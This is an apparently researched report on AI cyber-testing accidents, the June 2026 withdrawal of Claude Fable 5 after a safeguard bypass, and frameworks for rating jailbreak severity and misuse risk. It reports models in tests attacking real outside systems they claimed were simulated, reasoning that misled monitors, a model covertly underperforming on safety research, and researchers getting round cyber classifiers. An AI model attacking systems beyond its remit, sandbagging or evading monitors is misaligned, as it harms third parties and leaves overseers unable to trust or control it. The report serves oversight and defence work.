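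The main weakness of both investigations is that the replays were simulations, so a model was correct if it said nobody real would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its environment is simulated, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

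The explanation probably differs between models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Its behaviour looks more like a careless mistake than Mythos 5's does. The fact that Gemini stopped supports Google's view only weakly, because an internal Anthropic model also stopped when it identified its target as real but kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

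An agent's answers to direct questions may not predict its behaviour, so safeguard testers need to watch what it does during a long task. A test that asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would be acceptable, for example, could have given a reassuring result.

### Why capability tests carry this hazard

In most of these accidents, the testers wanted to know how well the model could attack, so they had removed the protections that might have stopped it. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The live monitors it has since built reliably catch the same behaviour.

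The expected number of accidents depends on three things:

accidents = number of runs × share of runs in which the model can reach real systems × share of those runs in which it attacks them

Capability tests tend to raise all three. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a release, often within 48 to 72 hours. Testers may allow internet access because attackers have it, and they give the model a target, hacking tools and many hours to keep trying. With so many runs, even a very low accident rate matters. If 1 run in 10,000 caused an accident, a testing company that did 20,000 runs would have about an 86% chance of at least one accident.

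Accidents are also hard to spot when the model is supposed to attack as part of the test. An alarm for hacking would go off constantly, so the monitor has to work out whether each target belongs to the exercise. Irregular's incidents usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps.

A safeguard test usually carries less of this risk because the safeguards stay on, and a successful jailbreak in a text conversation produces only an answer for the testers to read. But if testers jailbreak an agent that has hacking tools and a live internet connection, they have a capable model with weakened safeguards. The risk is then the same as in a capability test, so they need the same containment.

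### Containment and reporting

The simplest way to prevent test accidents is to keep the model off the internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But some realistic tests need a connection, and Irregular argues that a simulated attack without one can be a much less useful guide to real misuse.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October 2026 it had completed a first phase of changes and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, which testers must now justify instead of getting by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI also began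 monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It had also promised extra checks that each task has a permitted solution, so that a model doesn't look for one elsewhere.

Instructions are useful but can't replace these controls. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid real people. In the later replays, an explicit ban stopped most but not all of the attacks. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, login credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown.

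Monitoring needs to rely partly on evidence other than the model's own explanations. Anthropic tried new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, but these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation were persuasive. AISI discovered its accident through unusual network traffic, which a model can't explain away as easily. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

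Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It wants testers to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last check. It also plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, which could prevent cases where a developer tells its model it has no internet connection but the testing company has left one open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own measures, including requirements that outside testers must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards.

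Some of the accidents were discovered or disclosed only months later. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Google's case became public four months after the test. AISI published its report within a week of discovering the problem.

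Anthropic has promised regular reports on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it discloses and when. It has also given METR broad access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. AISI (2026) published its own investigation in October, on the same day as Anthropic's assessment of the accident, and like Anthropic is sharing the transcripts with METR. METR's reviews matter because Anthropic's first explanation, based mostly on what its model had written, lasted less than two months.

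## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed with officials about whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models.

### From release to withdrawal

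Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards and described it at launch as "safe for general use". Fable 5 was meant to be like Model B in the earlier example, a dangerous model with effective safeguards.

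According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although AISI made some progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower bypass within two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House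 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic kept them online. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everybody.

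### The safeguard finding

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her a copy and asked for her opinion. She has said that Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers found a way to get its help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

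Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day. But she also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). By the usual definition, this is a jailbreak because the model did something its safeguards were meant to block, even if a sensible developer would never have blocked it.

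Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then only get answers to requests in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

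Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it works only on requests in the safety margin or, sometimes, on ambiguous ones. It ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow harmful ones and universal ones. By the company's own assessment, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June is minor.

A wide margin also makes a model look worse in safeguard tests, because every harmless request it blocks gives a red team another block to bypass. A developer with looser rules would have had no bypass to report in this case, because its model would have helped without one.

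### The uplift finding

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the report's single exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no help with the tasks Amazon had chosen beyond what they could get from weaker models.

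The comparison relies on Anthropic's own account. The company had an obvious interest in the result, and it did not report how many attempts each model needed or how much help each received. In an open letter, security professionals agreed that other models have the same ability, and named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised the letter, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But Moussouris believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The other signatories mostly drew on their general experience of the models.

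Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept seemed to have alarmed the White House, but that only the restricted Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Amazon wasn't claiming Fable 5 could search a huge codebase for every flaw. The experts consulted by Saebo and colleagues often graded proofs of concept differently, so it isn't surprising that officials and security professionals disagreed so much about the same result.

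Even if every detail of Anthropic's comparison is correct, the tasks were too easy to settle the dispute. A test that Haiku 4.5 can pass can't measure what a much stronger model adds. Some of the flaws were also public, so the models may have learned about them in training. The comparison shows that the demonstrated results weren't dangerous, but an attacker might be able to get more from Fable 5 by the same method.

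In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi proposes a better experiment. Testers would take unpatched, real-world code with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some people would attack the code using Fable 5 and the bypass, and others would use the weaker models. None of them would know in advance where the flaw was. If the people with Fable 5 did no better than the others, the bypass would probably not have unlocked the abilities that worried the government.

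### The government's case

Officials described a much more serious bypass than Anthropic did. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and got no details in the first call.

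The comparison with weaker models didn't persuade the administration. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards matters less than the same flaw in Fable 5's, because GPT-5.5's abilities are less dangerous.

This reasoning can justify concern even about a narrow bypass, because somebody might widen it. The administration concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An intelligence service could spend months building on what Amazon's researchers found in two days. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

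But almost every model has narrow jailbreaks, and finding one doesn't show that anyone is close to finding a universal one. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI later found none either using fixed attacks. The worry would be more convincing if officials had shown some progress from the narrow bypass towards more dangerous behaviour.

The government says it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments and said the letter had not needed a review by other agencies. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*,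 2026). Neither official gave the results. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that it understood officials to have just one potential jailbreak.

Officials may also have had reasons for the controls besides the bypass. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part, while Sacks denied any link to their earlier disputes. If officials were mainly worried about who already had Mythos, testing Fable 5's safeguards could not have reassured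 them.

### The new classifier and its cost

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because the government had approved the organisations that would use it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

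By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Both claims come from Anthropic alone. The percentage also covers only one known technique, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed that an attack can be much more effective once someone adapts it to the defence.

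Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The trade press repeated this verdict, but Anthropic is still its only source. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that officials want closed. CAISI could resolve this with its own report, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

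Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase. According to Fortune (2026), the company had said at launch that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, without falling back to Opus 4.8. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on security work, because if one session in 20 involved security, the classifiers could reroute all of those sessions and the figure would still be 95%.

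In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. Organisations that can't get access to Mythos 5 have to use the weaker model whenever the classifier is triggered by mistake. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single them out.

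The fallback to Opus 4.8 creates a further problem, because that model found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison. If the comparison is right, the classifier withholds very little from an attacker who repeats Amazon's method. It would mainly help against a wider version of the bypass, and Anthropic has published no test of that.

### Promises of earlier testing

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised designated US government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic's staff would help the partners test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release. This goes further than Executive Order 14409, which has a benchmark for hacking ability but no test of safeguards. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, to share the new safeguards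 it builds in response so officials can test them, and to provide computing power for government research.

Earlier government access might not prevent another sudden withdrawal. The US government had already taken part in red-teaming Fable 5, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. But the government and Anthropic had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be before the company should withdraw a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

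The promises also cover only American officials. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept a later version, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Deciding on one result without the other

Mythos was very good at hacking, and researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. In their public statements, officials inferred from these facts that the bypass gave access to Mythos's abilities. But a capability test with the safeguards off shows only what a complete bypass would unlock. To learn what a partial bypass unlocks, testers have to run difficult tasks through it.

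A rule that any bypass justifies a withdrawal would take nearly every model off the market and discourage wide safety margins. But a regulator who looked only at Anthropic's comparison would have done nothing, which would have been a mistake if the same technique, with a little more work, had produced attacks that no weaker model could match.

The case can't show whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks, because nobody can know what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. It also can't show how often narrow bypasses grow into universal ones, which a government would need to know to decide how urgently to act on the next narrow bypass. To find out, researchers would have to follow many narrow bypasses for months and record how far skilled attackers could extend them. Anthropic's new programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks could supply some of the cases, if the company publishes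 what happens to them.

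## Methods for combining the two results into one judgement of risk

When officials and Anthropic argued over Fable 5, they had no agreed way to combine results about hacking ability and safeguards into one decision. Since 2024, developers and researchers have worked on several methods that could help. A severity scale rates a single known jailbreak. Capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. A safety case is a written argument that the whole product, including its safeguards, is safe enough to release.

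### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
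| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It adds nothing, or an expert has to sort good output from bad | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks and kinds of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It carries over to many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the known technique into a running attack? | The attacker needs a lot of skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
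| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could help even expert hackers but require such careful prompting that most of them couldn't use it.

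Scorers begin with capability gain. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, they rate it CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. They can raise that level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might do so because the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because no fix is likely soon.

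Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk. Anthropic suggests as much by calling the scale "logarithmic in spirit":

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If the scores were multiplied, zero gain would mean zero risk, and the rule that stops the scoring at zero gain has the same effect. A zero on another axis doesn't stop the scoring. This is sensible because a technique known only to a trusted researcher can leak, and one that works on a single vulnerability is still dangerous if millions of machines have that vulnerability.

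In a simple sum, a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for helping an expert. A well-known trick of modest use could therefore tie with a secret one that produces far more dangerous attacks, unless the scorers used their judgement to raise the second one's score.

### How the Log4Shell rating falls to zero

Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs. Anthropic imagines three versions of a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw, and the model does essentially the same thing in each. In two versions, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In the third, the date is today and every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

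Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the CJS scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10, because the flaw is as harmful as ever to an unpatched machine. A CJS level, however, measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, so it is valid only for the date and baseline used to score it. AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks suggests that some ratings could be out of date within a year.

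Anthropic also uses a moving baseline, the abilities of other widely available models, to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that those models can't easily find. Anthropic treats flaws that those models can find as low-risk, though the classifiers still block many requests to find them as part of the safety margin. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing its rivals' models to decide what to block.

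The bypass that Amazon's researchers found would probably rate CJS-0, because weaker models did the same work in Anthropic's comparison. That rating would be no more reliable than the comparison, which used only easy tasks.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so its proposal is more likely to become a common standard than Anthropic's.

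### Capability thresholds

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone can test them for jailbreaks. Most large developers base that choice on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could enable serious harm without additional safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how its members use them. The developer works out how attackers might misuse the model and tests the model's abilities before adding safeguards. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests how well they reduce the risk. It also tests the model close to release, in case later training has changed its abilities.

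The Forum also considered thresholds based on the computing power used in training and on risk itself. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk is the right thing to measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two.

The Forum's report lists the members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Some companies have several levels, and the table below gives the main one or two.

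| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
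| Meta | Take over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, or find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders fix them |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |

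A capability test can provide much of the evidence for whether a model has crossed Meta's or OpenAI's threshold, because both describe what the model does by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy comes close to Meta's first condition, although that network was smaller than most companies' and had no live defenders. The thresholds of Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft depend on uplift. Only three trials of people hacking with a model have been published, so those companies have to rely heavily on judgement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" have no agreed meaning, which makes it hard to compare the companies' decisions.

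The Forum also notes that the frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for what skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model. This is a serious gap because the hackers in Anthropic's espionage case were probably already skilled and used the model to save labour. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds could cover such a group, since neither is limited to novice attackers.

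A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, but the Forum doesn't prescribe how strong they must be or which ones to combine. Of the four imaginary models described earlier, A and B would both cross a typical threshold, and both developers could truthfully report that they had added safeguards. Only a separate standard for safeguard tests would distinguish A's weak safeguards from B's strong ones.

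The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company frameworks more broadly for having "weak teeth". They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Companies can also rewrite them at any time. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Outsiders therefore have to check which version applied when a model came out, although frequent revision may be reasonable when models improve so quickly.

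### The safety case for safeguards

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. The definition comes from a British military standard quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards prevent misuse.

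AISI researchers published a template for an inability case about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024). Such a case relies on capability tests and would suit Models C and D, which never broke into the practice network. The developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can no longer make an inability case and needs a control case.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer's main claim is that, with its safeguards, the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, T. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

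**Measuring the effort.** Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get the guarded model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they had got the model to fulfil over time.

The testers earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. Banning their accounts would slow the test down, so the developer instead tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account. A second red team measures that time.

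**Estimating the harm.** The developer then puts the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The risk in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, patient and impatient. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model:

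U = R(guarded) − R(none)

(The paper's printed formula for R(none) uses the success curve of the unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

The remaining step is to work out the success curve for the guarded model:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

One method adds the time needed to bypass the safeguards to the time an attacker would need with the unguarded model. Suppose an attacker with the unguarded model makes two harmful requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, or 30 days. If bypassing the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another 45 days, the attacker reaches the same 10% chance only after 75 days. The safeguards reduce the risk because many attackers give up before then.

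This equation combines the two kinds of test result. The developer uses capability tests to estimate p_unguarded and safeguard tests to estimate E(r).

The developer doesn't release the model if the estimated risk is above the threshold T. After release, the red team keeps looking for new bypasses, including on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

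Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to complete their attempts.

### Where the safety case is weakest

The uplift model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a widely shared jailbreak might tempt people who would never have tried otherwise. Another is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with a model without safeguards, although a real attacker would probably change the plan to avoid the requests that the safeguards block best.

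Of the method's assumptions, the one that fits hacking worst is that a successful attempt takes at least two weeks. Clymer and colleagues intend the method for many kinds of harm, but their formulas refer to attempts to make a pathogen, which is slow work. They acknowledge that the case is hard to make when a few requests can do great damage, and they leave very fast attacks as an open question. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over Zero Energy in 15.4 hours. At that speed, an attacker with a universal jailbreak could carry out more than 40 such attacks, one after another, in the developer's month.

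The developer must also show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The paper's evidence includes the judgement, made in 2025, that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research. If a model deliberately underperforms in capability tests, p_unguarded will be too low, and so will the estimated risk.

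### Developers scoring their own flaws

All of these methods leave most of the scoring to the developer, which stands to lose money from a bad result. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release, yet its head and his co-author write in AI Frontiers that developers contest the severity of its findings. Developers also set their own schedules for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The CJS rule against lowering a level only partly prevents biased scoring, because a developer can give low scores from the start. Developers have the most reason to score low on capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring.

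A shared scale would make these disputes easier to resolve. If the developer scores the capability gain at 0 and the finder scores it at 3, they can run the same tasks on the same rival models and compare the results. An outside scorer could also rate each serious jailbreak separately, and the developer could publish both ratings. Honest scorers would still sometimes disagree, as did the experts who graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues.

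### Uncertain estimates of uplift

The scale, many of the thresholds and the safety case all depend on estimates of uplift, and the evidence for such estimates is thin. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns evaluators not to present scores as complete measures of real-world risk. Errors can also multiply in the uplift model, so if the developer's figures for the number of attempts and the damage per success are both ten times too low, the estimated risk will be a hundred times too low.

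Clymer and colleagues call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Choosing cautious values for the parameters helps, but a developer that is too cautious will keep raising false alarms.

The risk model is more trustworthy for comparing two sets of safeguards on the same AI model. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results equally, so errors in them don't change the ratio between the results. A developer could learn that one set leaves half as much added risk as the other without knowing the total, though the answer would still depend on how patient attackers are. This comparison is useful for choosing between safeguards, but not for deciding whether the better set is good enough for release.

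### Narrow bypasses that add up

Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and a criminal has ten jailbreaks, each unlocking a different step. Every jailbreak would score low on breadth, but together they unlock the whole attack. Under Anthropic's draft, scorers can raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. The draft doesn't make clear whether they can also do this for a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at CJS-0 because it added nothing by itself.

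The safety case handles this problem better because the red team's curve counts every request that testers fulfil, by whatever means. Ten narrow bypasses that together cover all the requests therefore count the same as one universal jailbreak that took as long to find as all ten.

A developer could keep a list of unfixed narrow bypasses and regularly ask a red team to attempt a complete practice attack using all of them, rather than treating each one as an emergency. If the team failed, the developer would have some evidence that the bypasses together didn't yet pose a serious threat.

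Harm can also add up across attackers. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to weigh a little help for many novices against a lot of help for one attacker. The CJS scale has the same "boiling frog" problem as uplift trials, because it measures each jailbreak against the current baseline. A second rating against a fixed baseline would help with this too.

### Bug bounties and legal protection

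A developer can't rate or fix a jailbreak that it never hears about. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has also opened a programme to take reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many companies.

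The hypothetical developer in the safety case also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer learns what to fix, but a criminal can sell the same jailbreak again, and a reliable buyer may encourage more people to look for jailbreaks.

Rewards also have to cover the cost of the search. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a random search on Fable 5 at $14,000 or more, and few independent researchers would spend that much in the hope of winning a few thousand dollars.

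Bounty programmes need a quick way to decide which reports deserve payment. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, based on how many models and subjects a technique works on and how dangerous the answers are. The criteria don't compare those answers with what existing tools provide, so a finding wouldn't drop to zero just because rival models could give the same help. The score is therefore less useful for judging risk but more practical for a bounty, since a researcher can estimate the reward without testing every rival model.

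Outside testers also risk punishment. NIST's suggested waiver of the terms of service is for red teams, so a developer could still ban or sue an outsider who reports a jailbreak. A "safe harbour", a public promise not to punish anyone who tests in good faith and reports privately, would extend similar protection to outside testers. The promise would need conditions, because a criminal could also claim to be testing. A developer could require testers to register first, use stand-in tasks and report their findings within a few days.

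Telling one developer about a jailbreak may not be enough, because the same jailbreak sometimes works on several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. But the Forum's list of thresholds covers six companies and doesn't include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests.

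Developers and finders also have to agree on when to publish. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once it is public. The difference in risk is real, but scoring it this way also gives a developer a reason to keep the finder quiet indefinitely. With ordinary software, security researchers often address this problem by giving the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. For a jailbreak, the developer could publish the severity level, the baseline and the date of the fix by the deadline, and withhold the technique if it might still work on other models.
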